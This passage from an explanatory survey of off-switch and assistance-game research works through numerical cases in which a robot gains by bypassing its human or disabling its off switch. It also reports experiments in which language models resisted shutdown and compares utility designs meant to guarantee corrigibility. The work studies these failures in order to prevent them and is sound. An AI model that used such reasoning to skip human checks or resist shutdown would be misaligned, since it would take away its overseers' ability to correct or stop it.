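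This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent is free to choose after it hears the answer. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, so even a garbled answer can't lower such an agent's expected payoff. But a robot that defers has to follow the answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 2 percent, deferring to Alice has an expected payoff of 39.68. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would book the hotel even after a no, for an expected payoff of 40, the same as if it had never asked. Hearing her answer therefore makes no difference to Rob's expected payoff, but committing to follow it lowers that payoff by 0.32.

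Deferring therefore combines learning with a commitment to obey. In the original game the commitment doesn't make the robot worse off, because it would follow every truthful answer anyway. A robot can want to learn what people prefer and still not let them stop it, so Neth concludes that information is less closely connected to deference than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest.

A referee objected that Rob shouldn't always defer if Alice's answers are unreliable. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning is sound if its prior is reasonable, but a robot with a strange prior would reason the same way. The off-switch game was supposed to protect people when designers specify the wrong reward function. If misleading answers are possible, that protection depends on the robot's prior over human preferences, which is presumably just as hard to specify as the reward function.

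Designers could build the robot to assume that people's answers always reflect their preferences. Neth thinks this would seriously handicap the robot in the many tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### Other ways to find out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot can have a reason to bypass the human if it has other sources of information. How much it gains by doing so depends on how good those sources are and how much the human's answer would add to them.

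In the earlier calendar example, the calendar was always right. Suppose instead that it is right 19 times out of 20 about whether the owner is meeting anyone, that she also answers correctly 19 times out of 20, and that their errors are independent. If the robot relies on either source alone, its expected payoff is 2.75.

The robot does best if it looks at the calendar first. If the calendar is clear, the probability that she wants the change rises from 0.75 to about 0.98. Rebooking is then worth 3.79 and asking her is worth 3.73, so the robot rebooks without asking. If the calendar shows a meeting, the probability falls to about 0.14. Asking is then worth 0.17, compared with 0 for switching off, so the robot asks. Overall, the robot's expected value is about 2.80, and it asks on only 27.5 percent of trips.

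The robot gains 0.05 per trip by bypassing her when the calendar is clear. A small penalty for disabling the switch would prevent this, though the gain grows with the stakes and with the quality of the calendar's information. If she never made mistakes, the robot could consult the calendar and still lose nothing by leaving the final decision to her.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture", meaning that it depends on where else the robot can learn what it would otherwise have to ask. Designers have some control over this and could deny the robot access to the calendar, but it would then be less useful and ask more questions.

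### How likely are these failures?

Some of the conditions are certain to fail, because every question takes some of the owner's time and a useful assistant makes more than one decision. These failures are also the easiest to manage. Designers can add a "wait" command, and a robot that skips a question to save its owner's time still has no reason to disable the off switch.

Designers could in principle choose the decision rule, but it isn't clear that current methods allow this. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow such rules, but notes that nothing obviously corresponds to one in existing designs such as the transformer, the neural network behind most language models.

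Misleading answers and other sources of information are more serious, because no design can rule them out and only a little of either is enough to make a confident robot stop deferring. In the examples above, the robot gains very little by not deferring (0.32 out of 40 for the hotel), but that gain is calculated from its own beliefs. If its prior is badly wrong, the human could lose far more.

Neth argues that even if robots deferred in nearly all cases, a single failure that caused an irreversible change could be catastrophic. He adds that misleading signals are too common for anyone to assume that such failures will be extremely rare. He sees a dilemma for the project of provably beneficial AI. Interesting guarantees need strong assumptions that real machines may not meet, while weaker assumptions cover more machines but guarantee little.

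*Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites Neth among those who think that shutting down AI agents may be harder than it looks. Its distinction between resisting shutdown and causing a catastrophe applies here. A robot that books a hotel without asking might still defer before doing something that could kill everyone, since most goals would suffer in a catastrophe. This limits what follows from Neth's examples, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that the robot will defer, because one plausible case in which it won't is enough to defeat that guarantee.

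The paper also mentions a test by Google DeepMind researchers in which three leading language models stopped resisting shutdown once they were told how to comply. These models aren't players in an assistance game, but the result suggests that some apparent resistance comes from unclear instructions, which are easier to fix than lies or self-deception.

Conitzer (2026) argues in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that letting people decide about shutdown works only if they can judge when it is needed and act on that judgement. They may be tempted to keep a dangerous system running because it is useful. Conitzer explores giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down, with helping people as a secondary goal. The AI would run inside a deliberately weak barrier with an off switch just beyond it, so that any system capable enough to be dangerous could get out and switch itself off. Shutdown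 would then not depend on whether the AI found it worth asking a human. Conitzer acknowledges that the AI might pursue this goal in a harmful way, or might not manage to shut itself down until people had come to depend on it.

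## Must human preferences be complete and fit on one scale?

The calculations so far have given each outcome a single number, such as +4 for a good flight change and −8 for a bad one. This assumes that the owner's preferences are complete, meaning she can compare any two outcomes. It also assumes the Archimedean condition, under which enough of a lesser good can always make up for the loss of a greater one.

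Completeness can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose the earlier flight would get the owner home for her daughter's birthday but make her miss a hearing where she had promised to support a colleague. She may be unable to say which flight is better. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, a free coffee on the earlier flight would settle the matter.

The Archimedean condition fails for someone who wouldn't reveal a friend's secret for any amount of money, but who otherwise prefers more money to less. If we gave keeping the secret any finite value, a large enough sum would exceed it. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same.

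### Learning from comparisons

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli and colleagues assume the human has a single utility and ask how the robot would learn it. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message and the other player responds. Here the message is a set of comparisons, which in their example are between risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter. The robot then proposes a new recipe, and can use it at once, keep the human's current recipe or let her decide.

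The robot estimates the human's utility with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar recipes tend to have similar utilities. Each comparison she makes lowers the probability of the functions that disagree with it. The robot gets an estimate of every recipe's utility and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. If the human never errs, her comparisons reveal only the order of the recipes, so the robot's estimate of how much better one is than another depends heavily on its prior.

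A boundedly rational human adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the utility of each recipe before choosing. Suppose that, after seeing her comparisons, the robot's belief about the new recipe's advantage over the old one is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The paper's expected payoffs then simplify to the following incentive to defer:

$$\Delta = \frac{s^2}{q}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{q}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{q}\right), \qquad q = \sqrt{s^2+2\sigma^2}.$$

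$\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. This is Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with bell-curve errors in place of Boltzmann noise, and it leads to the same conclusions about when the robot defers to rational and error-prone humans.

The paper also tests these results with real learning methods. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Decisions were similar across three methods that tracked uncertainty, although two of them only approximated the correct distribution. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give only point estimates, such as ordinary neural networks.

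It seems too strong to claim that because the robot shares the human's payoff, she never gains by misreporting her preferences. In the paperclip example, a human with a slight preference for staples did better by acting as if she were indifferent.

### Payoffs with several parts

Benavoli and colleagues let the human have several utilities that she can't trade off against each other, so each payoff is a list of numbers. One act dominates another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. They find that deferring to a rational human is never dominated, but they state their results only for cases where one of the two acts dominates the other. When neither does, the robot is undecided.

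In their December 2025 follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the human keeps the status quo if the robot asks and she can't rank the acts. This can give the robot a reason not to ask. Suppose it thinks that the earlier flight is equally likely to be worth +5 for the owner's family and −1 for her work, or −1 for her family and +5 for her work. She can't rank either combination against her original flight, so if the robot asks, she keeps that flight and the payoff is 0 on both counts. Rebooking without asking averages +2 on both counts, so it dominates asking, even though she is perfectly rational. If she could reply "I can't decide, you choose", the robot could ask without losing anything.

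The follow-up's running example is an assistant that helps an employee of an online shop handle refunds. Each outcome includes the shop's cash flow and whether the decision follows the shop's returns policy, and the employee may have no fixed price in euros for breaking the policy. But when developers collect preference data for language models, they usually make people choose one of two answers, with no option to say that they can't compare the two.

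The paper models someone in this position as adding up her utilities with weights that vary a little from one choice to the next. If one option scores higher on all of them, she always chooses it. If the options involve a trade-off, she sometimes reverses her choice, which looks like an error to the robot.

Suppose the earlier flight is certain to be worth +4 for the owner's family and −3 for her work. She weights the two equally on average, but her weight on family varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. She approves rebooking whenever that weight is above 3/7, which is about 76 percent of the time. A robot that has settled on equal weights values rebooking at 0.5 and treats her refusals, the other 24 percent of her answers, as mistakes. Its incentive to defer is −0.5 × 0.24 = −0.12, so it rebooks without asking.

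This is a good argument against forcing people to choose, but it doesn't show that deference requires incomplete preferences. The robot bypasses her because it is certain. The paper's earlier results imply that an uncertain robot might ask her even if it modelled her preferences as complete.

A better reason to represent incomparability is that the robots Milli and colleagues studied, which learn to overrule people's mistakes, would also overrule choices that only look like mistakes because the options were incomparable. The follow-up shows that a robot can learn about such trade-offs if people can select both options. In one example, it recovered two separate utilities from 100 choices among 60 options, up to order-preserving changes of scale.

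### When the robot can't rank acting against stopping

Even when the robot knows that the earlier flight is worth +4 for her family and −3 for her work, its recommendation depends on the decision rule that its designers chose.

| Decision rule | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude only dominated acts | Either | Neither act dominates the other |
| Allow any act that is best on at least one count | Either | Rebooking is best for family, stopping for work |
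| Keep the status quo unless the change dominates it | Stop | The change is worse for work |
| Add the two values with equal weights | Act | 0.5 is more than 0 |
| Maximize the worst result over all possible weights | Stop | The worst results are −3 for acting and 0 for stopping |
| Minimize the largest regret over all possible weights | Act | The largest regrets are 3 for acting and 4 for stopping |
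| Put family first | Act | +4 is more than 0 |
| Put work first | Stop | −3 is less than 0 |

Both papers use the first two rules. These rules give the same result here but can differ when there are more options. A third flight worth +1 for family and −1 for work would be undominated but not best for either, so only the first rule would allow it.

These two rules also allow the robot to ask the owner, but they don't require it to. Much like a robot that is certain and faces a rational human, it has no reason to prefer bypassing her or asking her. To make it ask, designers would have to add a tie-breaking rule.

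A robot that can't rank its options may also make a series of choices that leaves her worse off. From the original flight, the first rule allows it to switch to the earlier one. It can then switch to another flight worth −1 on both counts, because that is better for work than the earlier flight. She ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing. The robot can avoid this by comparing whole plans instead of single steps.

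### Giving shutdown strict priority

The follow-up's argument for non-Archimedean utilities is about shutdown. It cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most of the language models tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.

In the paper's model, the robot chooses both a task action and whether to shut down. It should never block a shutdown that the human has ordered or cause one that she hasn't. Its preferences among tasks also shouldn't depend on whether it shuts down, and vice versa. This independence implies that its utility is the sum of a value for shutdown and a value for the task. The robot can then meet the other two requirements for every task only if the value for shutdown depends on her command. The simplest solution is a bonus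 $K$ for doing what she says:

$$\text{utility} = K \times [\text{the robot does as told}] + \text{task value}.$$

The bracket is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't. $K$ has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three such tasks need a bonus of more than 30. No fixed bonus is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2 and the robot couldn't rank obedient options by their task value. The paper therefore uses a lexicographic utility, in which the robot compares options first by whether they obey the command and uses task value only to break ties.

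This shows that strict priority works in the model, but not that safety requires it. A finite bonus is enough whenever the total value of the tasks has a limit. If the robot discounts each later task by a factor of 0.9, even an endless series of tasks worth up to 10 each is worth no more than 100 in total, so a bonus of 101 is enough. The word "requires" in the title is therefore too strong for both incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities. The case for uncertainty is better, but it also assumes, among other things, that the robot maximizes the human's expected utility and gets no separate reward for deferring. The paper leaves aside philosophical objections to making human preferences the target at all.

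Strict priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. In the paper's example, a robot that ranks not killing anyone above everything else may refuse to drive to get coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. According to the paper, shutdown is an easier case, because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot.

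But their solution depends on exact ties. In the model the robot either obeys or doesn't, so many options tie on obedience, and it can choose between them based on the task. In practice, hardly any two actions would give exactly the same probability of a successful shutdown. A strictly lexicographic robot would give up any task to raise that probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999991.

The robot could also learn the priority wrongly. If the training data don't record the human's orders, the robot will learn to prefer whichever she chose more often, shutting down or staying on. The paper therefore proposes building the shutdown part in and letting the robot learn only the task values. This is probably sensible, but it departs from Russell's third principle, because the robot's most important preference no longer comes from observing people.

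### Approximating strict priority with large weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, puts deference above the task without using infinite values. The robot's utility is a weighted sum of five parts. The weights below are one set that meets the paper's conditions if task values lie between −5 and 5. For simplicity, they also assume that any side effect incurs the full impact penalty.

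| Part | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 60 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 otherwise | 40 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 30 |
| Low impact | 0 if its ability to achieve various other goals is unchanged, down to −1 otherwise | 20 |
| Task | Between −5 and 5 | 1 |

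A robot that waits gets at least 60 − 30 − 20 − 5 = 5, even if everything else goes as badly as possible. A robot that acts without asking gets at most −60 + 30 + 5 = −25. The robot therefore always waits, however often the human errs and whatever either of them knows. The robot now defers because the designers reward it directly for doing so, not because it is uncertain about her preferences.

Nayebi calls this utility lexicographic, but it is an ordinary sum of real numbers and satisfies the Archimedean condition. It still gives shutdown safety because the task values are bounded, so it is a counterexample to the claim that shutdown safety requires non-Archimedean utilities. Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make a robot corrigible in every environment where the robot can replace its own rewards with much larger ones. The positive result is for a one-round game in which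 the robot can't do this.

A robot that always waits isn't necessarily beneficial. In one of the paper's examples, the task is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot is fully corrigible, but the human gets −2. The paper's guarantee that she gets at least 0 on average also requires Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

The robot may also influence her answer by choosing which truths to tell her. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact part to limit the damage. The proof assumes that the robot always has a truthful message with no impact penalty. If a useful task inevitably had side effects, the robot might prefer to tell her truths that lead her to refuse it.

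In practice, a robot would have to learn the five parts from data. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in its total utility and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which its plan falls short of the best one. In one round, the probability that it acts or switches off without waiting, lies or incurs an impact penalty is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right).$$

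The three $\Delta$s are safety margins, which for the weights above are 30, 30 and 10. If the robot plans perfectly and its total utility is never off by more than 0.1, the bound is 0.4/6, or about 7 percent. The theorem requires this limit to hold in every possible situation, although the abstract describes the guarantee in terms of mean-squared error. A network that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in an unusual situation, which may be when people need the off switch.

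The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because each safety margin must exceed anything the robot could gain in later rounds by violating that requirement now. Nayebi finds that suitable weights exist if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/3 at most, and suggests clipping the rewards of more patient robots. But the limit of 1/3 seems too generous. The margin for low impact is smaller than its weight $\alpha_4$, while the conditions force the four safety weights to add up to more than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. The margin can then exceed the largest possible change in later rewards only if

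$$\alpha_4 > 2\times 4.5\,\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which means that $\gamma$ must be below 1/10. A reward in the next round would then count for less than a tenth of one now, so the robot would hardly plan ahead at all.

The bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the errors by a factor that grows with each round. Even at a discount factor of 1/10, this factor is over a billion times larger for ten rounds than for one. The guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds covers almost no practical cases, because it requires the robot to achieve the maximum task value in every round without any errors.

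Nayebi requires any agents the robot creates to inherit the same five parts, but an attacker could still overwrite them. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi therefore proposes checking only a limited number of steps, which a randomized algorithm could do in a reasonable time. A check that relies on sampling could miss rare violations.

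## Must the two players agree on their strategies beforehand?

CIRL's optimal policy pair is the best that a human and a robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point this out, and add that a real robot would have to deal with uncertainty about the human's strategy. Someone who has just unpacked a household robot hasn't agreed on anything with it. She may not know that it learns from what she does, let alone what it will conclude from a particular action.

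The two players don't always need to agree on their strategies beforehand. In the office-supplies example, a human who only slightly prefers staples does best to make one of each item, so that the robot doesn't overestimate her preference. Teaching the robot in this way is better than acting as if she were alone because the robot makes far more items than she does, so what it learns from her turn matters more than what she produces. She benefits as soon as she starts teaching, even without an agreement, because a robot that expects her to act as if alone responds to each of her three options in the same way as one that expects her to teach.

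But the game is also stable when both players use a reversed code, in which she makes two paperclips to show that she wants staples and two staples to show that she wants paperclips. She loses a little on her own turn, but the robot then makes what she wants, and neither player can gain by being the only one to abandon the code. The average total is 68.28, compared with 69.27 for the usual code. If she uses the usual code while the robot uses the reversed one, the total falls to 24.80, less than half of what she would get from a robot that ignored her.

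Nobody would expect the reversed code for paperclips, but many signals have no obvious meaning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not settle how the players should choose among several optimal policy pairs.

### An imaginary coordinator

When two players have different private information, finding their best joint strategy is usually extremely hard. These problems are called decentralized POMDPs, and general algorithms for them can take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the human has only one piece of private information, $\theta$, and it never changes.

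The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see but doesn't know $\theta$. Before each round, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a list with one action for every possible $\theta$. The human takes the action listed for her own $\theta$. Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper states that the coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP with $|\mathcal{S}|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. For every policy pair in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

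The robot has seen the same events as the coordinator, so if it knows the lists, it has the same belief about $\theta$. After each human action, both rule out the values of $\theta$ for which the list prescribed a different action. If two histories lead to the same world state and the same belief, the best expected reward from then on is the same, so an optimal robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief.

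The belief is correct only if the human follows the lists. In the proof, the coordinator hands out the lists, but nobody hands them out in a real household.

### Planning with fewer lists

The coordinator still has a huge number of lists to choose from. If the human has $|\mathcal{A}^H|$ possible actions, there are $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$ lists. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking game. A human and a robot prepare a meal together, and only the human knows the recipe. In each step, each player can add one ingredient or do nothing. With two ingredients and six recipes, the human has three actions and there are $3^6 = 729$ lists for every step.

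Their method avoids the lists by planning backwards from the end of the game. When the algorithm evaluates a robot plan $\sigma$, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. It can therefore calculate what each action is worth to a human with a given $\theta$. This is her Q-value:

$$Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{\sigma(a^H)}(s').$$

Here $s$ includes $\theta$, $\sigma(a^H)$ is the rest of the robot's plan after it sees $a^H$, and $\alpha$ is the value of that remaining plan. The algorithm keeps the human's best action and discards the others. This reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$ without changing the solution. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory.

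The new method also works for humans who aren't rational. Instead of assuming that she takes the best action, the algorithm can average over her actions with any probabilities $\pi_H$ that depend on her Q-values:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H)\,Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma).$$

The method relaxes the assumption that the human is rational, for example by allowing a Boltzmann human. But her Q-values depend on $\sigma$, so she still has to know how the robot will respond to her. The method therefore still assumes that the two players' strategies are coordinated.

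One of the solutions requires the human to communicate her order in a way few people would think of. She wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, and the robot infers her choice from her inaction.

Malik and colleagues also simulated humans and robots whose expectations didn't match. Pairs with a rational human who taught the robot prepared the right meal 94 percent of the time, averaged over four robots with different models of the human, compared with 70 percent when the rational human acted as if alone. When the humans made Boltzmann errors, the rates fell to 91 and 41 percent. The robot's expectations mattered less. Averaged over the four humans, three of the robots succeeded about 76 percent of the time and the fourth 66 percent.

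In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with a robot that expected teaching and with one that didn't. Ten of them preferred the robot that expected teaching, but it was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes. The experimenters supplied some of the coordination themselves by telling participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught. Even so, many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both.

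### If only one of them expects teaching

A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach has to decide which mistake is safer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, answer this for any game with a common payoff. They define the players step by step:

- The literal human $H_0$ acts as if alone.
- The literal robot $R_0$ responds as well as possible to $H_0$.
- The teaching human $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does.
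- The robot that expects teaching, $R_1$, responds as well as possible to $H_1$.

If $U$ is the expected common payoff, then

$$U(H_0,R_1)\;\le\;U(H_0,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_1).$$

Each inequality follows directly from one of the definitions. From left to right, $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, teaching is an improvement with $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. So it is never worse to take a teacher literally than to look for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. (In Malik and colleagues' simulations, a robot that expected teaching did slightly better with a rational literal human than the robot with the correct model did. Exact best responses can't produce this result, so it is probably noise.)

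In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot has to learn from a human whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third, while a robot that assumes she is teaching lowers it to zero. If she wasn't teaching, the second robot's certainty is unjustified, and because it is certain, it sees no benefit in asking her.

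The theorem doesn't show which robot is better overall, because $R_1$ still does at least as well as $R_0$ with people who teach as expected. Milli and Dragan therefore tested both robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people, who had moved around a grid towards a goal. The grid had tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or penalised, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group simply earned points. The other group knew that a second person would learn from watching them, and that this learner's points would add to their bonus.

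As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. More surprisingly, the literal robot inferred the rewards at least as well from people who were trying to teach, though the difference between the two robots wasn't statistically significant. With simulated teachers, the robot that expected teaching had been clearly better. Real teachers evidently didn't teach the way that robot's model assumed, although the model came from cognitive science and its parameters had been chosen to match these people.

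Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model described only 70 percent of the second group better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the robot that expected teaching still beat the literal one, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways. The participants were teaching another person, and they might have taught a robot differently.

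Giving the robot a model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily help. Milli and Dragan show this with nine observations of people who have goal A or goal B. Three have goal A and six have goal B, and a third of each group takes the same ambiguous action. A robot that knows these frequencies but considers the goals equally likely learns nothing from the ambiguous action. A second robot wrongly believes that two thirds of the people with goal B take it. When it sees the action, it puts the probability of goal B at two thirds, which happens to be correct. It assigns the nine true goals a combined probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the robot with the accurate model. (The paper prints 8/81 instead of 4/27, which would reverse the result.)

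The second robot does better only because its error about behaviour makes up for its wrong prior. With the correct prior, the accurate model would give the same two thirds. So improving one part of the robot's model can make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

### Games that need only one round of reasoning

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a July 2026 paper by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University, defends the robot that expects the human to teach it. In its example, one block already stands on top of another. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth +1 and each wrong one −1.

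A human who acts as if alone puts her block at the side if she wants A. If she wants B, both positions are equally good and she picks one at random. Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability for A. If the robot assumes that she acts as if alone, then after seeing a block at the side it puts the probability of A at

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

The robot can't exceed this value in one step, however rational it believes her to be. In general, suppose that $k$ actions are optimal for her goal, that all of them are also optimal for one alternative, and that the alternative has $m$ optimal actions in total. The upper bound is then $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$.

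If $b$ is 0.2, the ceiling is one third, so the robot still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top, which completes B. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes B. She can't get shape A whatever she does, even though she is rational and the robot has updated its belief correctly.

A robot that expects teaching interprets her choice differently. It imagines a human who knows she is dealing with the first kind of robot and that this robot sometimes errs. This human would place a block at the side if she wanted A, because that gives her at least some chance of getting it, and on top if she wanted B, because that makes the robot's next move more reliable. The robot can therefore infer which shape she wants from where she places the block, and the team completes the right shape every time.

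Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning produces an optimal policy pair for the whole game if the game is "action-separable". This requires every goal to have its own signals, which a teaching human would never use for another goal. It also requires that the team do as well while signalling as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The time needed to find the solution grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

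Many games don't qualify. The human needs at least as many actions as there are goals, which excludes the earlier breakfast game because it has three drinks but only two signals. The office-supplies game is also excluded, both because $\theta$ can take infinitely many values and because teaching slightly lowers the human's reward on her own turn.

The method also assumes a lot of shared reasoning. The robot reasons about a human who reasons about a robot that reasons about a human acting alone. Both players have to start from the same prior and the same idea of what the human would do alone. Lazarski and Fisac compare this common starting point to a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on because it stands out, as when two people who can't communicate both pick noon for a meeting.

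The human's incentive to signal can also be very small. Suppose she believes that the robot makes Boltzmann errors with a noise level of 1. If she wants A, she expects 0.68 from a block at the side and −0.24 from one on top, so the choice is easy. At a noise level of 0.1, the difference shrinks to about 0.0025, which a perfectly rational human would act on but a real one would hardly notice. With no noise, she is indifferent between the two positions and the code disappears.

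With $b = 0.2$, the four possible pairs have the following expected payoffs.

| | Robot takes her literally | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Human acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The payoffs follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. A robot that expects the human to teach gains 0.4 if she does and loses 0.4 if she doesn't, so expecting teaching is better only if she is more likely than not to teach.

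Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more strongly to what people do, and so gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. They are right in this example, because a user who learns the code can get either shape, whereas she can never get A from the literal robot. They call the robot corrigible in this sense, which is different from letting people switch it off. But the user has to learn the code first, and the paper tests the method only in calculations, not with people.

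### Learning a model of real users

Another approach is to give up on finding an optimal pair of strategies. The designers instead fix a model of how people behave, and the robot finds its best response to that model. This problem is again a POMDP with one decision-maker. The human doesn't have to agree to anything, but the robot depends on the model being accurate.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this to building houses in Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint. Each correct change to a block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1. The task has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

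A standard trial-and-error learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it contributed only 7 percent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

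AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses both players' actions so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant then plans with a tree search, in which it simulates an action, draws a human response from the predicted probabilities, scores the result against the predicted house, and continues from there. After each batch of games, the network learns from the search results, the human's actual moves and the true blueprints. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's own building actions from 200 to 158.

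To build the simulated human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included an expert human assistant. They compared several models based on these recordings with models that maximize reward. After five minutes, real people had completed 42 percent of the house. One reward-maximizing model had completed 97 percent, a model that only imitated the recordings 17 percent, and a model that combined imitation with planning 44 percent. The combined model also predicted people's actions well. Assistants trained with this kind of model generally worked best with the other simulated humans, while those trained with reward maximizers did worst. Assuming a rational user therefore made assistants perform worse here, even though nobody was trying to deceive them or switch them off.

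In the final test, 16 new participants each built one house several times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant at 1.7, and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had placed wrongly, it often removed the other wrong ones.

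These participants had agreed on nothing with the assistant, so the study shows that a robot can be useful without an agreed strategy. Minecraft makes this easier than many tasks would. Each block the human places advances her goal and shows the assistant what that goal is, and a misunderstanding leads to only a few misplaced blocks, which either player can remove. She also knows exactly what she wants because she has a blueprint.

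The simulated human stayed fixed during training, whereas real users may change their behaviour as they get to know their assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning algorithms let both players adapt, but only if the human also follows a particular algorithm.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant could then learn to ask clarifying questions, because it would have several turns to find out what the user wanted. But it would learn to work with a simulated user, and real users might mean something different by the same words.

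## What changes with several humans or several machines?

If a robot works for two people, "the human's payoff" is undefined until someone decides how to combine their payoffs. Suppose the owner in the flight example is travelling with her partner, and they have to take the same flight. The change is worth +4 to her and −2 to him, so she wants the robot to go ahead and he wants to switch it off. If the robot adds the two values, the total is +2 and the robot should go ahead. If it counts his value three times as much as hers, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 and it should stop.

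Even if both people agree that the robot should maximize the sum of their payoffs, the off-switch theorem no longer applies directly. When one person presses the switch, the robot learns that the change is bad for that person, but the change may still be good for the two combined. Suppose the robot thinks the change is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −2 with probability 0.25 to each person, independently. Acting at once yields 5 on average. If either person can stop the robot, the change goes ahead only when both want it, so waiting yields 0.5625 × 8 = 4.5 on average. The robot therefore does better by acting without waiting for them, even though both people are rational and it values exactly the sum of their payoffs.

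If the switch works only when both people press it, waiting yields 5.25 and the robot defers. But if a bad change were worth −8 to each person, a switch that either could use would serve them better (4.5) than one that needs both (3). So designers have to decide who can switch the robot off, as well as whose preferences count.

### Weighted sums and different beliefs

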